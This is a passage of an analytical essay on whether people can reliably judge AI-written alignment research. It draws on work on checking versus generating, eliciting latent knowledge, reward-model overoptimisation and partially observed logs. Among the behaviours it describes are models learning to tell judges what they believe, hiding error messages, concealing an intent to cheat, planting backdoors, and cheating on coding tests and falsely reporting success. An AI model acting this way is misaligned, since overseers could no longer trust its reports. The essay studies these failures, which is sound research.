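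Most statements have had less scrutiny. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. In this version, $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a, b, c$ and every $n \geq 3$. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. This mistake is harmless because Lean will never accept a proof of a false statement. A true statement that is weaker than the one people wanted is dangerous, because its proof passes every mechanical test.

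Something close to this is already common. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 of them came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code in around 38 of those doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" on the cover could easily assume it did.

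Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond the standard library. In an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest ones.

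This problem would be worse for an alignment theorem. Number theorists have agreed for over a century on what the Riemann hypothesis means, so they only had to check that the Lean statement matched it. A judge given a proof that some model is "honest" has no older, agreed definition of honesty to compare it with.

### The argument for optimism

Few alignment questions come with a proof checker, so the case for a human-judged oracle needs a broader argument. It goes like this:

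1. In nearly every field, checking is easier than producing.
2. Alignment research is one of those fields.
3. So people can grade alignment research that they couldn't have written.

Christiano gave a strong version of the first premise in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), writing that in research and development verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He appealed to practical experience and gave no detailed argument. He also said the point isn't central to his own hopes for alignment.

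Most of the supporting cases come from Leike. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Companies assess their employees with far less effort than the employees put into their jobs, and if those assessments were worthless, firms that skipped them should be outcompeting the rest. His most relevant case is academic peer review. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write, and four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. When the conference sent papers to two separate committees, the committees made the same accept-or-reject decision 77% of the time.

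Chance alone could produce much of that agreement. If two committees each accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would agree 62.5% of the time, because both would reject most papers. Leike reports better agreement, 94%, on accepting the most highly rated papers. Even so, committees can agree and be wrong, since reviewers with the same training can share a mistake. The experiment does show that a short review gives some information about what experts will approve of, but an alignment judge needs to know whether the method works.

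Leike also gives exceptions. People can write their own signature more easily than they can tell whether a given signature is genuine. Consumers can't assess nutritional supplements without a laboratory, and many supplements don't contain what the label promises. Computer code is easy to check by running it, but a judge who suspects that it contains a trap must not start by running it. Leike thinks rewriting such code from scratch might be easier than finding the flaw. He also imagines a malicious AI that plants a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A judge who had never heard of this trick would approve the training code.

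Leike says his examples suggest but don't prove the second premise, that alignment is one of the easy-to-check fields. He also argues that if people can't check alignment research, a human researcher who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone either, and every developer would have to solve it again. Doubt about the premise, if sound, therefore counts against human research as much as against an oracle.

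This is a fair point, but human research has protections that an oracle's might lack. Someone replied to Leike that a human proposal may contain honest mistakes, but nobody has selected it for looking sound when it isn't. Colleagues also rely on knowing the person who wrote it. Another participant thought, contrary to Leike, that the danger was people being too easy to convince, because they fall for informal arguments with hidden flaws, as many examples in the history of philosophy show.

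The conclusion also goes further than the premises. The premises are that checking is *easier*, but the conclusion holds only if checking is *reliable* for answers at whatever level the oracle has reached. Leike himself separated these two claims in an online discussion. The strong claim is that people will accept hardly any bad proposals. They can turn down many good ones, because the oracle can always write more. Leike thought this claim was unlikely to be true, but said that if it were, plain training on human grades might be enough for a first useful system. He put his hopes in the weaker claim that, with AI help, people can check proposals better than they can produce them.

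### Answers too powerful to check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, rejects the conclusion for exactly the answers that would matter most. His *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the research institute MIRI, is a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster, and items 28 to 30 deal with checking:

- **28.** The AI is smarter than people in the area where they use it. They can't go through all the options it considered, or foresee everything its output will lead to.
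- **29.** The output takes effect by way of the real world, which people only partly understand. Inspecting the output therefore won't tell them whether the effects will be good.
- **30.** Suppose the AI plans a *pivotal act*, meaning something big enough to stop anyone else from building an unaligned AI. People can't do this today, so the plan must rest on facts that they don't know, and without those facts they can't work out what the plan would do.

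He concludes that no output is both powerful enough to save the world and checkable by people beforehand. Elsewhere on the list he compares the judge to someone in the thirteenth century who sees a complete, correct design for an air conditioner. This person couldn't tell why cold air comes out, because the machine depends on laws of physics that nobody had discovered yet.

Item 28 fails as a general rule, since nobody went through the options Claude considered before accepting the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Item 29 explains why that case is special. A theorem is true whatever happens in the world, but an alignment method has to work on a real system after release. The last step in item 30 is weak, because a person who didn't know a fact can often learn it from the answer and then test it. The thirteenth-century engineer could boil and compress things until the design made sense. But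 that would take a long time and many experiments, and Yudkowsky's main worry is that people won't get to learn from a failure that kills them.

Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that really work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. So he thinks people could probably use alignment research that they couldn't produce themselves. The imaginary textbook is useful because everyone knows it's right. An oracle could write a book that looked just as good, but readers would have to find out whether it was right.

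Christiano calls the claim that people couldn't verify such outputs "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He also objects to the idea of a pivotal act, arguing that no single output has to save the world because AI can lower the risk through many smaller contributions, such as advances in alignment research and convincing demonstrations of danger. If he's right, judges can evaluate a series of modest results instead of one enormous plan, and they can test many of those results on existing models. This weakens item 30 considerably, though it leaves open who would check that the results together lower the risk enough.

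### The ignorant client

Wentworth thinks that people who hand alignment research to an AI will be in the position of the client in a comedy sketch, which opens *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). The client orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can draw this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks that making the AI a better expert does little to solve this problem.

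An ignorant client can go wrong in several ways. The expert may hide problems in work that looks right. The client and expert may wrongly believe they understand each other. The client may hire the wrong expert, because recognising expertise takes some expertise. For an oracle, this last mistake happens in training, when a judge who can't tell expert writing on alignment from confident nonsense rewards the nonsense.

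Wentworth gives the example of an early language model that only continues text. Someone asks it whether people will be happy with the results of its latest proposal. A colleague inspects the model's internal activity and correctly reports that it is just working out what text usually follows such a question. Their boss is relieved and concludes that they can trust the answer because the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. Nobody notices that the answer has nothing to do with whether people will be happy. Wentworth guesses that at least 30% of people who hope to outsource alignment research to AI would spot this error, and he expects real errors to be subtler.

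This is worse than ordinary bad service because the client doesn't know that anything went wrong, and so can't fix it by trial and error. Wentworth's remedy is for the client to learn more about alignment, and he thinks even partial knowledge helps. For example, a boss who had thought about failures other than deception would be somewhat more likely to catch the mistake.

Several people replied that the sketch is a parody, and that outsourcing to experts happens all the time and mostly works. Patients get better, and companies run by people who can't program ship software. But these clients usually find out eventually whether the work was good, and in alignment they may not. Another reply was that the argument proves too much, because doing the research themselves won't help people who are too ignorant to recognise a good solution. A defender of Wentworth answered that people who want to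 outsource often haven't engaged with the hard parts, whereas someone who does the research learns what to look for. That defence doesn't apply to people who plan to outsource but do alignment research now, partly to be better clients later, as at least one participant said they were doing.

A later reviewer of Wentworth's essay took a middle position, arguing that a moderately ignorant client can get something out of an expert, especially one trained to explain itself well, because understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. But the reviewer added that the client can't test whether the training to explain carries over to alignment, and that a reckless company would consult its AI and then go ahead with a reckless plan. The reviewer thought outsourcing might help a developer that moved one step at a time and had strong protection against deception, though nobody yet knows how to build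 that protection.

### Where the two sides part

Wentworth and Christiano argued about this in an online exchange. Wentworth's position was that how easy a field is to check depends on whether people have found a robust formulation of the thing they care about, one that still holds up when tested hard. Mathematics, physics and computer science are easy to check where they have such formulations, but even within physics, checking gets difficult when a phenomenon lacks one. Alignment doesn't have them yet for its central concepts, so judges have nothing firm to check against.

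Christiano placed alignment somewhere in the middle, with some parts much easier to check than others. He also argued that robust formulations are themselves far easier for people to recognise than to invent, so an oracle might propose the missing concepts and people might see that they were good. He thought Wentworth was treating "recognition is not trivial" as if it meant "recognition is as hard as generation".

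Someone else used cryptography to show how the effort behind checking can go unnoticed. They guessed that designing AES, a standard encryption method, took a tenth of the effort people had already spent learning to tell good methods from bad ones, mostly by finding ways to break them. Nobody can yet prove that AES is secure. Checking a new design looks easy only after a field has done the work of learning how to check. Alignment is a young field and has done much less of that work.

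The sharpest disagreement was over a counting argument. Wentworth considered all the ten-page documents that a given judge would accept as good alignment proposals. He argued that requiring them to actually be good adds a complicated condition, which should cut their number exponentially because the space of documents is so large. Another participant illustrated this with made-up numbers, supposing that $2^{200}$ proposals look promising and $2^{100}$ of those are also right. A document drawn at random from the promising ones would then be right about once in $10^{30}$ draws. Giving the judge more time shrinks the promising set, but not by nearly enough on these numbers.

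Christiano answered that the same reasoning would imply that almost all persuasive proposals from human researchers are worthless, which they aren't. Wentworth replied that people can inspect and trust their own thinking, and don't rely on the finished text alone. Christiano thought the argument was obviously missing something, because it implied that checking is useless until the judge is nearly perfect. Wentworth agreed that this was the point on which they differed.

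A simpler calculation shows why Wentworth and Christiano can both sound reasonable. Suppose a judge approves 90% of sound answers and 10% of unsound ones. If half of the oracle's answers are sound, 90% of the approved answers are sound. If only one in a hundred is sound, about 8% of the approved answers are. Wentworth counts as if the oracle picked at random from everything persuasive, which makes the share of sound answers tiny. Christiano expects the share to depend on who or what writes the answers, and on how hard it is to fake good work when well-informed judges examine it at length.

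The two sides disagree mainly about what an imperfect judge's approval is worth when the question has no robust formulation, not about whether checking is easier than producing. Wentworth has guessed that Christiano believes something stronger, that verifying solutions is generally "easy", though another reader called this a poor description of Christiano's views. Wentworth thinks the judge's approval is worth very little in such cases. Christiano thinks its value depends on the judge's skill at that kind of question, and may be high. Yudkowsky thinks it is worth nothing for the most powerful answers. The counting argument seems too crude to settle this, because no oracle picks its answers at random. Christiano's side hasn't settled it either, because its examples come mostly from fields where real-world results eventually reveal the judges' mistakes.

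### A number, an experiment, an argument

Some strands of alignment may be easier to check than others. Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it.

The easiest research to check is testing whether a proposed change improves a fixed measurement. Much of the work on making AI more capable is like this, and parts of alignment can be too, such as reducing how often a model flatters its users or cheats on its tasks.

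The questions in normal science are vaguer, such as whether an experiment was good and whether an explanation fits the rest of the data. People have a fairly strong record of answering them, which Carlsmith attributes to experiments that keep correcting the ideas and to formal methods such as mathematics. He counts a lot of alignment research as normal science, including the finding by Betley and colleagues that models trained to write insecure code become misaligned in broader ways. Another judge can repeat that experiment on a different model, and rival explanations predict different results. Such work may even be easier to check than biology, because researchers can inspect a model's internals, change them and rerun the model quickly.

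People have little way to check conceptual research except by thinking and arguing about it. Philosophy and long-range forecasting are the standard examples, and Carlsmith considers the human record in them much weaker than in normal science. Research is classified by how it can be checked, not by the kind of thinking behind it. Relativity was a great conceptual leap, but it counts as normal science because it made predictions that astronomers could test. In alignment, conceptual research includes proposals for supervising AI that nobody could yet try, attempts to define agency, and overall arguments that a system is safe. Some of this work becomes testable later, but a judge who has to grade it now can't use those tests.

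Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building a first AI able to do alignment research as well as top experts will mostly take much more of the experimental work people already do, rather than major conceptual advances of this kind. He also points out that the judge of such a system only has to recognise work as good as that of the best people, not know the final truth. Philosophers often agree that a paper is good while disagreeing about its conclusion. But a developer that plans to act on the conclusion needs more than agreement that the paper is good.

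Bowkis and colleagues draw the lines differently, using a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks that Leike made on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, in 2024. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria but can still be easy to judge. For instance, people are very good at telling whether a picture contains a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes that true. The problem is hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is *systematically* flawed, so asking more judges gives the same wrong answer with more confidence. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that an invisible medium, the aether, carried light, and physicists abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905.

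They are also less hopeful than Carlsmith here. They think science progressed despite poor individual judgement because scientists could keep trying and failing, and that this worked less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. Researchers can safely fail as often as they like in alignment experiments on stand-ins, but not when they move from the stand-ins to a powerful new model. Carlsmith's optimism about normal science therefore seems justified for the experiments themselves, but less so for what people conclude from them about the next system.

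Leike wrote on X that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. He gave this as the reason Anthropic first had its automated researchers work on the problem of weak supervision.

### Five questions for an oracle

Put together, the two schemes sort some typical questions roughly as follows.

| Question | Kind of research | Crisp or fuzzy | How a judge can check the answer | What remains a matter of judgement |
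|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prove this theorem." | Normal science (mathematics) | Crisp | Run a proof checker | Whether the theorem states what was wanted |
| "Find a training change that halves cheating on our coding tests." | A number to raise | Crisp | Train the model and count | Whether the tests catch the cheating that matters |
| "Does training on insecure code make a model misbehave elsewhere?" | Normal science | Partly fuzzy | Repeat the experiment and vary it | Why it happens, and whether future models will do the same |
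| "What does it mean for a model to have a goal of its own?" | Conceptual | Fuzzy and probably hard to supervise | Look for counterexamples and argue | Nearly everything |
| "Is this evidence enough to deploy the model?" | Conceptual, at least in part | Fuzzy and hard to supervise | Check each piece of evidence | What the pieces amount to together |

A competent judge with some computing power can check the first three questions, and an oracle that answered only these would already be valuable. But each still has an entry in the last column. On the coding tests, for example, Carlsmith mentions an experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalized a model during training for writing down its intention to cheat. The model stopped writing down the intention but kept cheating, so a judge who counted only stated intentions would have seen an improvement.

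Crisp tasks also contain fuzzy decisions. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an AI agent searching another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the result. A judge can rerun all the code without examining these choices, which then affect the answers to larger questions, such as whether the experiment was valid.

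The judge can run few experiments to answer the fourth question. Suppose the oracle proposes a definition of "having a goal". The judge can try it on familiar cases and reject it if there is a single clear counterexample. If the judge finds none, the definition may be good, or the judge may not have thought of the right case. As with the rooms, it is easier to show a flaw than to show that there are none. The answer also matters for proofs, since any theorem about a model's goals has to start from a definition of them.

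The last question is how likely a new AI system is to be safe, given all the available research. Bowkis and colleagues call this combined estimate an overall safety assessment. A judge can do every small check correctly and still get this estimate wrong. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming, and that all rely on the same theory of how models behave. To use invented numbers, if each paper's method would wrongly clear a scheming model half the time, and the errors are independent, a scheming model gets past all ten about once in 1,024 times. But if there is also a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and all ten methods miss the scheming when it is, the model gets past them about one time in ten. A judge who read every paper carefully and found no mistakes, but treated the papers as independent, would underestimate this chance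 by a factor of about a hundred.

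## What the judge's mistakes teach the oracle

A judge who treats ten related papers as independent evidence makes one bad decision. If the judge's verdict is also a training grade, the mistake also makes the oracle more likely to write whatever earned that grade. How much harm this does depends largely on whether judges' mistakes follow a pattern.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose answer A is better than answer B, but hurried judges pick A only 70% of the time. One verdict is weak evidence, but if 101 judges compare the answers independently, the majority picks A more than 99.99% of the time.

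Developers rarely ask 101 people about the same pair, but a reward model gets a similar benefit by pooling verdicts on many similar answers. If a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of verdicts is reversed, an answer that should win a share $p$ of its comparisons wins $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$ instead. With 20% of verdicts reversed, an answer that should win 90% of its comparisons wins 74%. For any $\varepsilon$ below one half, an answer that should win most of its comparisons still does.

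Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tried this with a large AI model in place of the human judge. They added noise that changed 33.6% of 300,000 verdicts. Reward models trained on the noisy verdicts still improved with more data along much the same curve, only less tidily. (The noise mostly hit close calls, which is the mildest place for it.)

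Random errors still cost something. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple case in which an answer's score is its true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Picking high scores then partly picks lucky noise. An answer that scores 4 points above average is really better than average by only

$$4 \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)},$$

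which is 2 points if the two variances are equal. The developer gets less than the scores promise, but a higher score still means a better answer on average.

Now suppose 70% of judges pick the *wrong* answer, so that asking more judges makes a wrong majority more likely. For example, judges might trust a test for honesty more when the report includes a graph of the model's internal activity, even if the graph has nothing to do with honesty. Every batch of grades then has the same bias, and training on more grades only makes the reward model predict more precisely how much a graph raises the grade.

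In item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, a list published by MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that the best predictor of the grades people give also predicts their errors, because those errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable". In item 18, he notes that a high grade can come from a good answer, but also from deceiving the judge, or from corrupting or replacing whoever gives the grades.

He concludes that a powerful AI that perfectly maximised its grades would kill the people giving them. This conclusion depends on the AI pursuing its grades extremely hard and being able to act on the world. The point about predictable errors depends on neither, so it also applies to an ordinary oracle with no plans.

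### Two policies that fit the same grades

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes what an oracle might learn from such grades. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault by controlling machinery too complicated for the owner to follow. The owner therefore relies on a *predictor*, a model that forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The AI carries out whichever sequence has a forecast that looks good.

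Some sequences look good because they tamper with the camera or swap the diamond for a fake. The predictor must represent the tampering internally, or it couldn't forecast the footage correctly. So the developers add a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on answers people gave after watching the footage.

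The reporter could learn either of two policies:

- The **direct translator** works out what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond and says that.
- The **human simulator** works out what a person watching the footage would believe and says that.

An oracle faces the same choice. It can say what it knows to be true, as a direct translator, or what the judge would believe, as a human simulator. Suppose training uses 1,000 yes-or-no questions about AI systems, and the judge has 30 of the answers wrong. The direct translator agrees with the judge on 970 questions, while the human simulator agrees on all 1,000. Training that rewards agreement therefore favours the simulator, and its entire advantage comes from the 30 questions the judge got wrong.

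Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains that if even one answer in the training list is marked incorrectly, the rule "tell the truth" no longer fits the whole list, but "tell the questioner what they think is true" still does. Asking the AI whether it is now honest wouldn't help, because an AI following the second rule would say yes to a questioner who expected a yes.

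The simulator needs only a good model of what judges believe and doesn't have to be hostile. An oracle trained on huge amounts of human writing probably has such a model already.

These two policies are extremes, however. An oracle could also answer honestly in general and copy the judge only on subjects where the judge made mistakes during training. That policy would also agree with all 1,000 answers. So the argument shows that mistakes pull training away from the direct translator, but not how far. A developer might end up with an oracle that repeats its judges' mistakes on a few subjects, which is bad but much less bad than one that tells them only what they expect to hear.

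### Grades with no mistakes

An obvious repair is to remove the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues are fairly hopeful about this part, and suggest several ways to do it:

- Penalise an answer only if the judge is confident that some alternative is clearly better. An honest answer then loses nothing on matters of taste.
- Train an AI critic to point out how the judge might be wrong. The judge can then decline to grade doubtful cases.
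- Learn from fewer examples. If 10,000 are enough, an error rate well below one in 10,000 does little damage.
- Look for the few examples that push training hardest towards the simulator, and check them again or throw them out.

They think even one error in a billion might be achievable with enough care. That error rate may be realistic for questions like whether a diamond is in a room, but it is hard to imagine for "Is this evidence enough to deploy the model?", because careful experts can all be wrong about that in the same way.

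But suppose it works, and every grade is correct because the developer trained only on checkable questions. The direct translator and the human simulator now agree with the judge on every training question, so they get identical grades. They differ on the questions left out, which are the ones the developer most wanted to ask. Which policy the oracle learns then depends on the training method's *inductive bias*, its tendency to find one solution rather than another when both fit the data equally well.

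Researchers can get more informative grades by asking questions whose answers the grader knows but an ordinary judge wouldn't. In the vault, a human operator could secretly tamper with the camera and then grade the reporter's answers. In alignment, a researcher could plant a fault in a small model and grade the oracle on whether it reports the fault. A simulator that copies an ordinary judge would fail these tests.

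Christiano and colleagues reply that training could find a better simulator. Suppose people could think of a hundred ways to tamper with the camera, and the operator uses number 9 while the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates a person who checks all hundred will answer correctly whichever of them the operator uses. It will still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands, whereas a direct translator would report it. If AI assistants teach the operator more physics, the reporter can simulate a person who has learned the same physics. The simulator is then as good as the best-informed judge, but it still falls short of a direct translator wherever the AI knows something that judge doesn't.

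Another idea is to break the tie by preferring simpler policies. Translation looks simpler because the predictor has already worked out where the diamond is, while a simulator has to imitate a whole human thought process. But as Astral Codex Ten explains, an AI that thinks in terms of individual atoms might not store "the diamond" in any single place. Translating could then be more complicated than simulating a person, and the preference for simplicity would favour the wrong policy.

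The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a different tie-breaker, which rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A simulator can defeat this too, by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations a person would think possible.

Christiano and colleagues reason about the worst case, rejecting a method as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. Their counterexamples therefore show that error-free grades are not enough to rule out a simulator, but not that real training will produce one.

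### What approval is worth after training

Suppose a developer's oracle writes 1,000 answers, and one in ten is sound. Judges approve 90% of the sound answers and 20% of the flawed ones. If training then rewards approval, and the flawed answers become more convincing as a result, judges might approve 60% of them.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound answers approved | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
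| Flawed answers approved | 180 of 900 | 540 of 900 |
| All answers approved | 270 | 630 |
| Share of approved answers that are sound | 1 in 3 | 1 in 7 |

The approval rate has risen from 27% to 63%, but the oracle produces exactly as many sound answers as before, and an approved answer is now less than half as likely to be sound. A developer who watched only the approval rate would think the oracle had more than doubled in quality.

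In general, if a share $b$ of answers is sound, judges approve a share $s$ of the sound ones, and the false acceptance rate is $f$, then the share of approved answers that are sound is

$$\frac{bs}{bs+(1-b)f}.$$

All the numbers here are invented, and the most doubtful assumption is that $b$, the share of answers that are sound, stays at 10%. Training on grades normally makes answers better as well as more convincing, because often the easiest way to satisfy a judge is to be right. With false acceptance at 60%, $b$ would have to reach 25% for approval to be as reliable a sign of soundness as it was at the start. If $b$ reached 50%, approved answers would be sound 60% of the time, and the training would have been well worth doing. Whether training helps therefore depends on whether soundness or persuasiveness grows faster. Soundness has a good chance of doing so on checkable questions, but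 nothing in the grades favours it on the rest.

The example also treats every answer as either sound or flawed, so a small error in a graph counts the same as a false proof that a model is safe. And it assumes that the judges don't change, though they might notice the oracle's habits and become stricter. Finally, the 1-in-7 figure matters less if approved answers are easy to test afterwards. A developer can try seven changes to a training method and keep the one that works, but can't release seven models to find out which safety argument was right.

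### Judges who see only part of what happened

Judges can also make mistakes because they don't see everything. This matters for research agents, whose work may fill thousands of lines of logs that nobody reads in full.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses a small example in which an agent installs software and a judge reads the log. The agent can add a short command that throws away error messages. When the log contains nothing about a program, the judge has to guess whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install it. If the judge thinks hiding is unlikely, a missing entry looks better than an error message, and the agent learns in training to hide its errors. If the judge is suspicious enough, the agent has no incentive to hide them. In simulations, the agent's behaviour switched at exactly the level of suspicion that the theory predicted.

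Suspicion can backfire, though. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent asks for a long, detailed log, which the judge would rather not read. If the judge is suspicious when there is no message, the agent learns to produce the log every time.

The general result covers both cases. Let $G$ be the true value of what the agent did, and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the value the judge expects from what they saw. The *overestimation error* is $\max(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}-G)$ and the *underestimation error* is $\max(0,\,G-G_{\text{obs}})$. Write $\bar{E}^+$ and $\bar{E}^-$ for their averages under a policy. Lang and colleagues then compare the trained policy with the truly best one and define two failures:

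- **Deceptive inflation**: the trained policy has a higher $\bar{E}^+$, and it looks better to the judge.
- **Overjustification**: the trained policy has a lower $\bar{E}^-$, and it is truly worse. The agent has paid a real cost to make a good impression.

Their theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the judge sees. If training finds a policy that looks best but isn't, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, at least one of the two failures must occur. The gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is equals $\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$. The trained policy looks better than the best one but is worse, so its gap must be larger, which requires a higher $\bar{E}^+$, a lower $\bar{E}^-$ or both.

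If an oracle writes forty pages on honesty, deceptive inflation could mean leaving out the three test runs that failed. Overjustification could mean filling thirty of them with reassuring detail, leaving little room for the method.

Lang and colleagues consider a developer who tries to correct for the judge's limited view, knows exactly what the judge concludes from each log, and has unlimited grades. Even this developer can only sometimes recover what the judge really wants. If a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent used the error-hiding command, the developer can learn from the grades only an average of how much the judge values those two outcomes, and values that fit the grades perfectly can still reward hiding errors. In four toy tests where ordinary training failed, taking the judge's view into account produced the best policy in three, though the researchers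 attributed one of those three to luck.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the idea. Its example is an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes hovered between the ball and the camera, and judges who thought it had grasped the ball approved. A developer who knew what the judges believed could credit the approval to "grasping the ball" rather than "hovering in front of it". Lang and Forré prove when this correction removes all ambiguity. Roughly, the judge's beliefs across all the observations must span every combination of relevant features that could actually occur.

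This is theory, and so far nobody has used it to train a real oracle. It also replaces one difficulty with another, because the training system needs its own way to tell whether the hand has grasped the ball or, for alignment research, would need its own way to tell whether the research is sound. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal representations of large AI models might provide this, which comes close to requiring the direct translator again.

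### Optimising a model of the judge

This kind of training has two gaps, one between the truth and the judge's verdict, and another between that verdict and the reward model's prediction of it. Researchers have measured the second gap in detail.

Gao and colleagues ran the classic experiment in 2022. Because human grades are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model as the judge. They had it grade 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these to train smaller reward models. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. In the simpler of their two methods, *best-of-n*, they had a language model write $n$ answers and kept the one that the smaller reward model scored highest.

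They measured optimisation by the *KL divergence*, which says how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 6 for a thousand answers and 10 for sixty thousand. Writing $d$ for its square root, they found that the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score climbs to a peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. At twice that distance, the formula says, the whole gain has gone. The smaller reward model's own score keeps going up. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula.

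Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the fall in gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model worked much like stopping training early, and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from that model.

Aouad and colleagues returned to the question in September 2026 with a larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They asked how far one can safely optimise with a given amount of data. In their theory and experiments, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

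$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. So $K$ should grow with the logarithm of $M$. A smaller $K$ wastes data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The returns to more grading are also poor. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the limit on the gain by only about 40%. An alignment oracle, whose judges might need a week for each comparison, would be near the bottom of this range.

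These experiments don't measure judges' mistakes, because they treat the gold model's verdict as the truth. If developers closed the second gap completely, the oracle would be very good at writing what judges approve, but the first gap would be just as wide. The rise and fall might also be harder to notice with human judges. Gao and colleagues could see the gold score drop. Developers could use fresh human grades to check whether approval was dropping, but those grades wouldn't reveal a fall in soundness if approval kept rising.

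### Why the remaining errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers make mistakes too, and they also write for reviewers' approval. Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in AI research will nevertheless be harder to catch, even if no AI is trying to sabotage anything. (They also expect AI papers to share more of their errors with one another.)

The main reason is optimisation for approval, which goes further for an AI than for a person. Training removes the errors that judges notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose a batch of reports starts with 100 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and training removes 95 of the obvious ones. The batch now has 25 errors instead of 120, but 80% of them are subtle, compared with 17% before. A judge who had learned from the early reports that a careful read catches most errors would now be badly wrong. Bowkis and colleagues add that continued training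 could make the errors themselves harder to see, as happened to the flawed answers in the acceptance example.

AI systems also make unfamiliar mistakes. The agent that gave away the purpose of its test in a file name made a simple one, which is easy to fix once somebody notices it. But models can sometimes recognise who or what wrote a text from subtle clues, so a test's style might give it away in ways a human reviewer wouldn't know to look for.

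More research also means more errors in total, and people who must review many reports quickly will catch fewer of them. Bowkis and colleagues worry especially about agents that invent their own measures of alignment. If a measure has a hidden flaw, all later work that tries to improve the measure inherits that flaw.

Some arguments may be impossible for people to follow. A solution for very advanced AI might depend on concepts people don't have, or on patterns a model has learned from more data than anyone could read. Being more careful wouldn't help a judge evaluate such an argument, unless a machine could check it.

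The evidence is still mostly indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests from spring 2026 on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The tests show that models will produce misleading work under pressure, but people caught it, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The claim about approval is the most convincing of the four because it follows from how the training works. Whether the remaining errors will outnumber those in human research is much less certain, and the paper says only that they could.

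### Optimising less, and hoping for honesty

One reply is that developers don't have to optimise hard. Yudkowsky's warning in item 20 is about perfectly learning and perfectly maximising the grades, and real training does neither. Developers can stop early, or set a KL budget based on how much data they have.

The mildest version uses grades only as a filter. If the developer in the acceptance example discards the answers the judges reject but doesn't train on the verdicts, a third of the approved answers will be sound, however many the judges read, because nothing has made the flawed answers more convincing. The judges have to grade about eleven answers for each sound one they approve. After training, they would still have to grade about eleven, but they would approve six flawed answers along with each sound one instead of two.

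This seems to avoid the worst of the problem, but it also gives up most of what the training was for. An oracle that is right one time in ten stays that way unless it improves some other way, such as by practicing on problems that a measurement or a proof checker can grade. A KL budget of the kind Aouad and colleagues describe keeps the reward model's scores from rising beyond what the judge would give, but it doesn't reveal when the judge's own verdicts have stopped tracking the truth.

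The other reply is that an oracle may generalise towards honesty, which Christiano and colleagues thought plausible at first sight. The AI already has to understand the situation to make its predictions, and the most natural way to answer a question may be to put that understanding into words. If training tends to produce the direct translator when the grades are perfect, it should still do so when they contain few enough mistakes, though how few is unknown.

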